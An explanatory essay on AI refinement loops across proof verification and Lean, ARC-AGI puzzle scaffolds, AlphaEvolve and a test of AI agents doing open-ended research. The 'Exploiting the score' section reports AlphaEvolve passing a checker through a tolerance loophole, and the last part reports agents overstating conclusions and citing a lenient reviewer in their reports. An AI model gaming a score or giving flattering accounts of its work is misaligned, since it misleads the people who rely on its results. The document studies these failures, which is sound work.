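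Repeated checks help a great deal if their mistakes are independent, since a wrong proof then passes only if every check misses the error. They help much less if the checker can't detect some flaws at all. The last column below shows the case where 1% of wrong drafts pass every check, but a single check still passes 5% of wrong drafts overall.

| Checks a proof must pass | Right proofs that pass | Accepted proofs that are right, independent mistakes | Accepted proofs that are right, with 1% invisible |
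| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 49% | 49% |
| 2 | 81% | 94% | 79% |
| 5 | 59% | 99.999% | 76% |
| 10 | 35% | Almost 100% | 65% |

If the verifier cannot detect some flaws, extra checks eventually do harm, because they keep rejecting correct proofs but do not remove the wrong ones that remain. At these rates, only about one correct proof in 850 would pass all 64 checks, so DeepSeek's rule works only with a verifier that rarely rejects a correct proof.

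Real checkers seem to miss some of the same errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven that no system found were all omissions, made by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake. A missing case in a proof is also an omission, but results from psychology papers may not carry over to proofs. Litvak also didn't count false alarms.

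A model that checks its own claims can be far too lenient. In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), agents working on ten mathematical tasks reviewed their own results before storing them for later use, and rejected 3 of 831. A fresh verifier then re-examined 206 of the stored results and rejected 20. The researchers selected many of those 206 deliberately, so the rate may not hold for the rest, but even one wrong result can undermine any argument that relies on it.

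### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A person or model writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. If a step fails, Lean points to the line and shows what is still unproved, and a model can use this to revise the proof. One model can write the proof in prose and another can translate it into Lean. In *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), Gemini wrote the proof and Claude turned it into about 10,000 lines of Lean.

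In the formula, Lean reduces b to practically zero for the theorem as stated, so everything accepted is right, whatever the values of q and a. If the model fails to translate most of its good proofs, the loop wastes time, but the proofs it accepts are just as trustworthy. More drafts are worth having because each is another chance to be right, and Lean rejects the wrong ones.

But the statement in Lean must be the intended one. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians translated 50 theorems by hand and reviewed the results. Audits by Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then led them to mistakes in 11 translations. In seven other cases, the published paper had left out an assumption the theorem needed. The kernel can't catch a mistranslated statement, so a human or model still has to read and check it. The statement is much shorter to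 read than the proof, but checking it matters because a misstated theorem may well be easier for a loop to prove.

A Lean proof also does not show that the written proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of the correct (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to turn this argument into Lean, the model returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Lean therefore confirmed that the theorem was true but did not check the user's written argument.

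### Research problems

On open problems, right drafts may be so rare that a checker passes far more wrong ones. Google's Aletheia, an agent built on Gemini Deep Think, uses the same kind of loop as Huang and Yang's. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes its parts as a generator, a verifier and a reviser. According to Liu, Aletheia solved four open problems by itself in a study of 700 posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. If only four of 700 drafts were right, the checker in the example above would also pass about 35 wrong ones.

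In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released First Proof, a test of ten lemmas from their own current research. A majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's proofs, and experts judged about five of OpenAI's to be correct. Experts had to read the proofs to check them, and this is slow and hard to scale.

FrontierMath is easier to mark, because its problems have definite answers that a program can check. In a blind test by the research institute Epoch AI, Google's system in *AI co-mathematician* (2026) solved 23 of the 48 problems (48%) in the original version of Tier 4, the hardest set. Its base model solved 19%. By September, models had saturated a corrected version of the set. These scores are strong evidence that models can solve very hard problems, but weaker evidence that they can write proofs, since a right answer may rest on a bad argument.

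The later results were claims about open problems, some checked much more thoroughly than others. The table shows their status in November, mostly as Liu describes it. The share of manuscripts with formal proofs comes from Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

| Claim in 2026 | Formal proof | Other checking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture (OpenAI, May) | – | Nine mathematicians verified and explained it |
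| Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions (found with Claude, July) | In Isabelle, another proof checker, within a day | Terence Tao explained it |
| Ten results in mathematics and computer science (OpenAI, August) | In Lean, all ten | Some researchers suspect that key ideas came from their unpublished work |
| Blow-up in the Navier–Stokes equations with an outside force (OpenAI, September) | In Lean, about 230,000 lines | Disputes over credit and the formal statement |
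| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI, October) | In Lean, about 42% of main results | Three withdrawn, at least 14 revised |
| Riemann hypothesis (found with Claude, November) | In Lean, reportedly about 17 million lines | A short explanatory note, no conventional paper |
| Blow-up in the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force (found with heavy use of AI, November) | In Lean, about 600,000 lines | No independent check yet |

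The Jacobian counterexample is the easiest of these to trust because it is an explicit formula. Checking it means multiplying out a determinant and confirming that the formula sends two different points to the same place. The evidence is mixed on whether models need scaffolds. OpenAI attributes the unit-distance result to a general-purpose model, without a scaffold to search through proof strategies. But Liu reports that GPT-6 Astra couldn't find a new proof of Hartshorne's conjecture, a known result in algebraic geometry, even with expert guidance. Pharos, a scaffold from Liu's group, found one by itself with the same model in 20 hours.

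### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), about ten thousand agents found the proof in 88 hours, and a second model formalised it in another 17 hours. The proof allows an outside force to act on the fluid, a case Liu distinguishes from the unforced problem. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, called the problem "apparently" solved but still has to verify the proof.

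The Lean code and the 166-page manuscript don't match exactly. In one lemma, Bastounis and colleagues found that the written version bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the Lean version needs five and proves its bound differently. They conclude that the Lean proof doesn't establish that the written one is correct, though they don't claim the written proof is wrong. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it.

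The 722 October manuscripts cover 372 families of related results, from about 4,000 problems OpenAI gave an unreleased model. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. If so, most of the drafting and checking for each one happened inside one long run. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician, regards OpenAI's claim as unverified until others can use the model.

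About 9% of the problems led to a published family of results. In the invented example, the checker accepted almost the same share of drafts, and half of the accepted proofs were wrong. A perfect checker would also accept 9% if the model solved 9% of its problems, so the number of papers doesn't show how many are right. Sutherland expects most to be correct or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results without a Lean proof, which are more than half of the total.

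The errors found so far fit that expectation. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one that the other two depended on, and it revised 14 more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Liu reports that his group's checker, OSVerify, found mistakes that OpenAI's model had overlooked in each of 11 manuscripts, though a mistake can be anything from a slip to a fatal gap. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of them had a Lean proof.

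The two claims of 20 November depend even more on formal checking, since very few people could read millions of lines of Lean. To check the Riemann hypothesis claim, an outsider only needs to run the kernel on the code, confirm that it adds no axioms, and read the statement and definitions, which are a tiny part of the code. The new Navier–Stokes proof can't yet be fully checked, because it relies on numerical work that its creators haven't released.

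## ARC puzzles: revising programs against worked examples

Lean checks every step of a proof, but the ARC puzzles allow an exact check on only part of the problem. Chollet published them in 2019 along with his definition of intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A loop can test a proposed rule on the worked examples any number of times, but it can't test its answer for the new grid.

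### A small puzzle

In this invented puzzle, each number stands for a colour and 0 is the background:

```
Example 1             Example 2             New grid

0 4 0      0 0 0      6 0 0      0 0 0      5 0 0
0 0 0  ->  0 0 0      0 0 2  ->  0 0 0      7 0 0  ->  ?
0 0 0      0 4 0      0 0 0      6 0 2      0 0 0
```

The coloured squares seem to fall to the bottom. In the new grid the 5 is directly above the 7, so most people would expect the 7 to land on the bottom row with the 5 on top of it.

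Suppose a model's first program turns the grid upside down. That works for Example 1, but in Example 2 it leaves the 2 in the middle row. The scaffold runs the program, finds two wrong cells and sends them back to the model. The second program copies each coloured square to the bottom of its column. It fits both examples, so the loop stops. On the new grid, however, the program copies both squares to the same cell, so the 7 overwrites the 5 and the answer is wrong.

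A correct program always passes the worked examples, but a wrong program can pass them too. Running the check again doesn't help because the puzzle's examples are fixed.

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a real puzzle with the same trap. The puzzle's examples show water flowing downwards, and one test grid adds walls that block the water. Most of the solutions Land's system generated ignored the walls.

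Real grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each puzzle typically comes with about three worked examples. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that the puzzles assume only knowledge that children have by about age four, such as what an object is and how to count. A solver gets two attempts at each new grid. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, keeps the format but uses more complex rules. Each puzzle in its test sets was solved by at least two members of the public.

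Scores on different sets aren't directly comparable. Anyone, including a company collecting training data, can download the public set. The "semi-private" set of 120 puzzles is unpublished, but ARC Prize has sent it to commercial models during testing. Unless stated otherwise, the ARC-AGI-2 scores below are for the semi-private set.

### Evolving instructions and code

The early loops on ARC-AGI-1 relied on generating many programs. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* describes generating about 8,000 Python programs per puzzle and using the worked examples to select among them. Later in 2024, Jeremy Berman reached 53.6% with a method based on genetic algorithms, according to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub*. His method scored each program on the examples and had a model write new versions of the best ones.

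For ARC-AGI-2 he replaced Python with English, because many of the new rules were awkward to write as code. Berman, in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, describes the loop, which uses xAI's reasoning model Grok 4 throughout:

1. The model writes 30 sets of instructions for solving the puzzle.
2. Further calls apply each set to the worked examples, and the scaffold scores the results by how many examples, or how many cells, come out right.
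3. If no set is perfect, the model revises each of the best five. Its prompt shows the output beside the correct grid, with the differences marked.
4. If there is still no perfect set, the model gets five of the best together and writes five new ones that combine their strengths.

This scored 29.4%, when the best language model on its own scored 16%. But a model has to carry out the English instructions and may make a mistake, so a correct rule can fail the check, which can't happen with a correct Python program. Trelis, in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, adds that the approach was impossible with models weaker than Grok 4.

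Of the 40 attempts allowed per puzzle, 30 are independent first drafts. Berman doesn't compare his loop with 40 independent drafts, so the 13-point gain doesn't show how much the revisions contributed.

Eric Pang also used Grok 4 but kept Python. His system stores programs in an initially empty library and uses them to guide its work on later puzzles. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, reports that it scored 26.0% at $3.97 per puzzle, compared with 16.0% for Grok 4 alone. Most of the other loops start from nothing on each puzzle, so Pang's is closer to what Chollet means by acquiring skills. Chollet's measure would still count the experience that went into the library, and the released version came with 538 programs built from the training puzzles.

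SOAR, the method in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, also changes the model's weights. A program that fails one puzzle is a correct solution to another puzzle whose outputs are the ones the program produces. For example, the upside-down program above would solve a puzzle about flipping grids. SOAR turns its search attempts into solved puzzles this way and fine-tunes the model on them, whereas STaR needed the right answer as a hint to learn from a failure. SOAR solved 52% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles.

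More recent loops give the model more detailed feedback. Imbue (2026) gives it a score for each example and a picture of its output with the wrong cells highlighted, and has it explain the rule in words before writing code. The prompt also includes the unsolved grid. In the invented puzzle, the model could use that grid to detect that two squares share a column, but the scores could not show how to handle them.

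### What Poetiq's loop cost

Poetiq, an AI company, built the loop with the clearest measured gain. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) describes how it works. The model writes code for a puzzle, and the scaffold runs the code, checks the result and has the model fix any errors. The scaffold combines the answers from several independent runs. It also decides when a solution is good enough and the loop can stop, which Poetiq calls self-auditing.

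ARC Prize tested the system with Google's Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025. The model alone solved 31% of the puzzles at $0.81 per puzzle attempted. Adding the loop raised accuracy to 54% at about $31 per attempt, roughly 38 times the cost. This works out to about $2.60 for each puzzle the model solved alone and about $130 for each additional puzzle solved with the loop.

That was still better value than Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's mode that reasons for much longer, which scored 45% at $77.16 per puzzle. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* also reports that Poetiq's system makes fewer than two requests per puzzle on average. This is hard to reconcile with a cost 38 times that of the model alone, so the claim may refer to a different configuration.

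The table compares systems from around the end of 2025, using figures from ARC Prize and Land.

| System | Outside scaffold | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (preview) | No | 45.1% | $77.16 |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | No | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop | Yes | 54% | $31 |
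| Land's system | Yes | 72.9% | $38.99 |

Within about a month of Poetiq's announcement, GPT-5.2 alone scored 52.9%, almost matching Poetiq's score at a sixteenth of the cost. Poetiq then ran GPT-5.2 in its own scaffold and reported 75% for under $8 per puzzle. That result is for the public set, so the two scores are only roughly comparable, but it suggests that the loop still helped and that a better model made it much cheaper to run.

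Poetiq's results don't separate the effect of correcting errors from the effect of running the model more times. A fair test would be to spend $31 per puzzle on generating programs independently, discard those that fail the worked examples and choose the most common answer among the rest.

### Twenty-nine attempts and three judges

Johan Land, an independent researcher, got the highest score in the table with a system that mostly avoids revision. It generates up to 29 candidate answers using GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Eight come from reasoning about the grids as text, ten from looking at them as pictures and eleven from writing code. Three calls to GPT-5.2 then judge the candidates. Each call reads the reasoning behind all of them at once and chooses two answers, and a points system picks the final two.

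Land analysed a run on the public set, which has 167 test grids. At least one candidate was right for 144 of them, and the system solved 128. By his figures, choosing the two most common answers from the varied attempts would have solved 120, or almost 72%. The judges added eight more grids for 13% of the total cost.

The judges were most useful when the majority was wrong. On one grid, 12 candidates gave the same wrong answer, eight gave another, and only one was right. A judge worked out that the candidates used the same main rule but differed at the edge of the grid, so it used its two guesses to cover both possibilities. But on 17 grids the judges missed a correct answer that was among the candidates, as in the example with the water and the walls.

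Land reports that iterative refinement made the candidates less varied and lowered performance. In one method he tried, the first call wrote hints for the second, and in another, one stage identified the objects in the grid and the next identified the transformation. In both, an early wrong idea could limit everything that followed. Detailed instructions on how to reason also lowered performance, and he ended up with a very short prompt. This fits Sutton's warning about hand-built methods.

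However, he never compared independent attempts with successive revisions at equal cost, partly because a full run cost about $2,400. In the public test, his code-writing candidates ran and corrected their own programs. They couldn't do this in the semi-private test because ARC Prize had to use an OpenAI setting that disabled tools. The overall score was only about three points lower, so revising the code may have added little to such a large set of candidates, but the puzzles were different and many requests to OpenAI failed during the run.

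### Did newer models absorb the loop?

Land expected the gap between his system and single models to narrow, and it soon disappeared. Later in 2026, an updated Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5%, both without a scaffold built for the puzzles. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, about level with the previous best at a slightly higher cost, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

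Custom outside loops can still produce very high scores. Confluence Labs, a start-up whose system has models write programs, claims 97.9% at $11.77 per puzzle. This is the company's own figure for the public set, so it doesn't establish an advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol. But such a loop is clearly no longer necessary to do well on ARC-AGI-2.

The models may now carry out the refinement loop within their own reasoning. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Deep Think used 138,000. Chollet and colleagues also quote passages in which Claude Opus 4.5 finds that a proposed solution breaks a constraint and goes back to the puzzle. ARC Prize (2025) predicted that general refinement methods would move "behind the API", meaning developers would build them into the service customers call. The training of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 makes this plausible.

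The scores don't measure how much of the improvement came from better revision. A newer model might simply write a better first draft, or it might have trained on more puzzles like these. Long reasoning isn't proof of useful checking either, since Gemini 3 Pro solved that puzzle with 96 tokens.

Scaffolds still affect results, but the useful ones are becoming more general. OpenAI says two settings that help a model retain what it has learned tripled its scores on the interactive ARC-AGI-3 games. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepts general-purpose settings like these in official tests but rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. This rule favours short, general scaffolds that would support the 2023 proposal about composed language models.

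### Refinement without words

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, refines an answer without using language at all. It has only 7 million parameters, against 137 billion for the LaMDA model that played twenty questions. It keeps three sets of numbers: x represents the input grid, y the current answer and z its working. One network, f, updates them in two stages:

z ← f(x, y, z), repeated n times

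y ← f(y, z)

The first stage improves the working, and the second uses it to write a new answer. The model goes through both stages up to 16 times. The answer, y, is like the draft in a draft-and-refine loop, and the working, z, is like a scratchpad that nobody can read. There is no separate critic. TRM isn't a language model cascade, since no text passes between steps, but it is a useful comparison because it seems to show that a very small network can do a lot by repeatedly revising its answer. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

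TRM learns the rule of a puzzle during training, not during its 16 steps. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how this family of models is tested. Training includes the worked examples from the test puzzles, and the program expands each puzzle into 1,000 variants by changing the colours and turning or reflecting the grids. When the model answers, it receives only the new grid and a learned label for the puzzle, called an embedding, which has to carry everything the model learned about the rule. Berman's loop instead uses the worked examples to check each draft.

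*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) examined the trained Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) that ARC Prize had tested and found that most of its performance came from the first recursion step. Voting across many variants of each puzzle also improved performance a lot, and the model depended completely on the puzzle labels. Recursion might still have helped during training by teaching the network to improve imperfect answers, and the analysis covers only one trained model. Even so, the findings give little support to the idea that TRM solves puzzles by repeatedly revising its answers.

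An ordinary small network can do about as well as TRM. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a transformer from scratch in an hour and a half and scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Like TRM, the transformer was trained on the test puzzles' worked examples and used a learned label for each puzzle, so these two features may explain most of TRM's success.

Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-parameter transformer that scored about 76% on the public ARC-AGI-1 set and 17% on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers first tried to train a scoring function for an evolutionary search. The search worked less well than they had hoped, and the model they had built only to supply it with candidates gave better results.

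### Is the reasoning tied to knowledge?

Chollet and colleagues argue more broadly from the 2025 results that current systems can reliably automate a type of task if the model has enough knowledge of the field and the task provides feedback that a program can check. They think reasoning in these systems, unlike human reasoning, depends on the model's knowledge.

Chollet and colleagues' most direct evidence that models have trained on ARC puzzles is a line of reasoning from Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize's prompt gave the grids as plain numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC does. Its training data therefore almost certainly included many ARC puzzles. Chollet and colleagues believe this familiarity helps models solve even unpublished test puzzles in the same format. They can't tell how much it helps or whether developers intended it.

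Poetiq responds to this sort of concern by saying that its system never trained on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, though it concedes that the models inside it may have. Land points out that his system scored only about three points lower on puzzles he hadn't used during development. It also scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private set, although he designed it without using any ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. These results are good evidence that he didn't fit his scaffold too closely to particular puzzles, but they don't show what the underlying models had already learned about the format.

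NVARC, the best open system in the 2025 competition, deliberately used such preparation. It had to run within a budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, too little for long chains of thought. According to NVIDIA, the team used large models in advance to create many synthetic puzzles, trained smaller models on them, and then trained the smaller models further on each test puzzle's examples. NVARC scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2's fully private set at $0.20 per puzzle. The organisers' target for the 2026 competition, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, is 85% within the same kind of cost limit.

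Some solvers don't need prior knowledge, however. CompressARC, a network with 76,000 parameters, starts from random weights for each puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes. It looks for the shortest description of the examples, and it solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles. But CompressARC scored only 4% on ARC-AGI-2, and it isn't a language model, so the claim about language models could still be true.

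Loops could help with these puzzles because the feedback is checkable, which is the second condition. But testing against the worked examples can't distinguish between two rules that both fit them. In the invented puzzle, a solver that knows falling objects pile up will prefer the right rule, and more testing on the examples can't replace that knowledge. The high scores of 2026 suggest that models have become much better at choosing among rules that fit, which could reflect better general reasoning or more experience with similar puzzles.

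It is hard to tell which, because nobody has an independent measure of how much a model has learned about a field, so any failure can be put down to a lack of knowledge. Puzzles in an unfamiliar style are a better test. The Decoder reports results from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles created by Guanghan Ning. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Claude Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before making a move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize, however, attributed Opus 5's large gain on ARC-AGI-3 to better reasoning.

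Berman holds a similar view to Chollet's. After collecting more than 100,000 reasoning traces, he described "dead reasoning zones", in which a model thinks for 20 minutes, calls a plainly lopsided object symmetrical and can't see the mistake when corrected. He believes that models learn logic separately for mathematics, code and other fields, and that reinforcement learning could eventually teach them to reason consistently in every field. His traces come from 2025 models, and the much higher scores since then suggest that models now fail this way less often, at least on ARC puzzles.

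The contrast with people is the weakest part of the argument. Chollet designed the puzzles to require only what every young child knows, so human solvers also have all the knowledge they need. Their success shows that they can combine familiar ideas in new ways, but it can't show that human reasoning works equally well without such knowledge.

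## AlphaEvolve and AI-run research: loops with and without an automatic score

Unlike ARC puzzles, open research problems have no known answers, but in some fields a program can still measure how good a proposed answer is. Google DeepMind built AlphaEvolve for such problems and has used it to break a number of mathematical records. Most research has no such measure, and in 2026 several teams began to test what AI agents can do in such research.

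### How AlphaEvolve works

The user of AlphaEvolve supplies a starting program, marks the parts that models may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it. The starting program can be very crude as long as it runs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop that follows:

1. The scaffold draws a "parent" program from a database, plus a few other programs as inspiration.
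2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and any background material from the user.
3. A model proposes edits to the parent. Each edit gives a passage to find and the text to replace it with.
4. The scaffold applies the edits, and the score function tests the new program. Cheap tests come first, so weak programs never reach the expensive ones.
5. The new program goes into the database with its scores.

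AlphaEvolve's database keeps a varied collection of good programs in partly separate populations, so that one early success doesn't crowd out everything else. A fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, generates many ideas, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally adds better ones.

AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch (2023), used the same idea on a smaller scale. It evolved a single Python function of up to 20 lines, needed millions of samples from small models, and gained nothing from larger ones. AlphaEvolve can rewrite hundreds of lines in any language, needs thousands of samples, and gets better results with more capable models.

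### Forty-eight multiplications

Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices by the schoolbook method takes eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48.

The saving grows when a program applies the method to blocks within blocks. For matrices with 1,024 (4⁵) rows and columns, the number of multiplications falls by about 10%, from 49⁵ (about 282 million) to 48⁵ (about 255 million).

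Methods of this type all have the same form. Number the entries of the two matrices a₁ to a₁₆ and b₁ to b₁₆. Each multiplication combines a weighted sum of the first with a weighted sum of the second:

mᵣ = (Σ uᵣᵢ aᵢ) × (Σ vᵣⱼ bⱼ)

Each entry of the answer is then a weighted sum of these products, cₖ = Σ wᵣₖ mᵣ. A method with 48 products has 16 weights of each of the three types per product, or 2,304 in total. The method is correct for all matrices only if these weights satisfy 16³ = 4,096 equations exactly.

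The researchers started AlphaEvolve with an ordinary numerical optimiser, which begins with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error in the equations. The score function ran each evolved optimiser from several random starts on a range of matrix sizes. It gave higher scores to optimisers that found methods with fewer multiplications, and to those that found them from more of the starts. It also rounded every weight to the nearest whole or half number before checking the equations, so a method that was only approximately right would fail.

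Over 15 rounds of edits, the language models improved the optimiser by making the starting weights smaller, adding random noise to help it escape poor solutions, and penalising weights that were far from whole or half numbers. The improved optimiser, not the language models themselves, then found the 48-multiplication method.

Whether the new method sets a record depends on what a method is required to do. An earlier method uses 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic with two numbers, 0 and 1. Other methods use fewer than 49 but can't be applied recursively to larger matrices divided into blocks. The new method also uses complex numbers, and multiplying two of them takes at least three multiplications of real numbers, so it doesn't reduce the number of multiplications needed for a single pair of real 4 × 4 matrices.

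### Records, margins and a fair comparison

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems that ask for a mathematical object with some property, such as a tight packing of shapes. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them, though some of those results may be the best possible, and beat it on about 20%. Some of the improvements are tiny. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 spheres around a central one so that all of them touch it, one more than the previous record, and it lowered a bound in a problem of Erdős in the sixth decimal place. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems behind the new results and advised on how to set them up. Because experts thought these problems suitable, the 20% success rate would probably be much lower for open problems in general.

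Google also reports that a new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of its computing capacity, and that faster matrix code cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The faster code is a small example of a model speeding up the training of its successors, though Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and note that each cycle takes months.

AlphaEvolve's most useful experiment for judging loops removed one component at a time. One version kept giving the models the same starting program instead of the best results so far. That amounts to independent drafts, and with the same computing budget it did clearly worse on both tasks, matrix multiplication and the sphere problem. Removing the background material from the prompt also hurt both. On matrix multiplication, results got worse when the system used only a small model, could change only one function, or could not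 improve its own prompts. Each version ran only three times, but the experiment shows that building on earlier drafts beats starting again when there is an exact score. It is better evidence for refinement than Poetiq's or Berman's results on ARC, where nobody compared methods at equal cost.

Later systems suggest that the loop matters more than Google's implementation of it. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source counterpart that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. Researchers have also used AlphaEvolve to prove that certain problems, including a version of the travelling salesman problem, are hard to solve even approximately. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* requires that either a computer can confirm the proof of such a discovery or an expert certifies it.

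### Exploiting the score

A program may get the highest score because it exploits a fault in the scoring code. Tao described one such case on his blog, from his work on *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a large follow-up to the original experiments. The task was to arrange points so that each had several others at exactly the same distance from it. Computers store most numbers only approximately, so the checker accepted distances that were equal to within a small tolerance. AlphaEvolve placed many of the points almost on top of one another, so the differences between their distances fell within the tolerance and the arrangement passed without solving the problem.

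Rounding the weights in the matrix problem closes off this sort of loophole, but somebody has to think of it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, reports that they worked for many months to find the hidden constraints and the scoring that would lead the system to valid solutions. They often learned what they had left out of the problem only when they saw the loop's output. A search with an automatic score therefore still depends on human judgement, much of which goes into writing and repairing the score.

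### Two questions without a score

No automatic score can measure the value of a typical research paper. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two questions from papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. The people who had spent months on each question then marked the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

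The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had six days, web access, GPUs for experiments and $3,000 for model calls. An agent could start other agents for parts of the work, including a reviewer that saw only the finished paper and the conference's review form. It could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing services.

The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the 11 colleagues who predicted what would go wrong had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. People stepped in three times: to patch a bug in OpenClaw, to extend the deadline by a day, and to ask for a more readable rewrite.

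On a scale from 1 to 6, the papers scored 1 ("strong reject") and 2 ("reject").

The paper that scored 1 was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical records. These models can become inaccurate without warning when new data differ from the examples they received. The agent's task was to design an alarm for this that used the model's inner workings. It tried a few internal signals, found that none beat ordinary methods, and concluded that no internal signal does. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". He knew from experience that those signals don't work, but their failure doesn't rule out all the others. The agent then recommended an alarm based only on the model's outputs, which Nguyen considered a copy of published methods. It beat two established alarms on artificial changes to the data. The agent didn't compare the alarms on real changes,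 where its own alarm's score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 (0.5 is no better than guessing).

In the other paper, the agent investigated whether a language model's personality traits could be measured and controlled as directions in its weights. The agent chose five traits, such as formal and cheerful, and trained models to show them. David Africa, the reviewer, saw no principled reason for the choice and noted that the results didn't extend to ten traits. The agent measured each trait mainly by the share of words typical of it in the output, but it had trained the models on text full of those words, so the measure was nearly circular. The paper's headline result, that changing the weights controlled traits no better than an existing method, also undercut the project.

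The main grounds for rejection were badly chosen evidence, conclusions that went beyond it, and too small a contribution. Both reviewers also found the writing hard to follow, and both papers broke the conference's page limit. Neither reviewer complained of broken code or invented results, and Nguyen praised the first paper's honesty about its limitations.

### A critic that found the faults

These agents ran a draft-and-refine loop, and their own reviewer did a fairly good job. It never accepted a draft in about 15 rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that Africa and Nguyen later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats.

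On RefineBench, strong models could usually fix a fault once the program had identified it, and the failed criterion often indicated what to add. Addressing a criticism such as "The data can't support this conclusion" instead requires a new experiment and perhaps a new idea. The critic also listed fatal flaws among minor ones, and mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts firmly rejected. The most lenient outside service recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that in their final reports.

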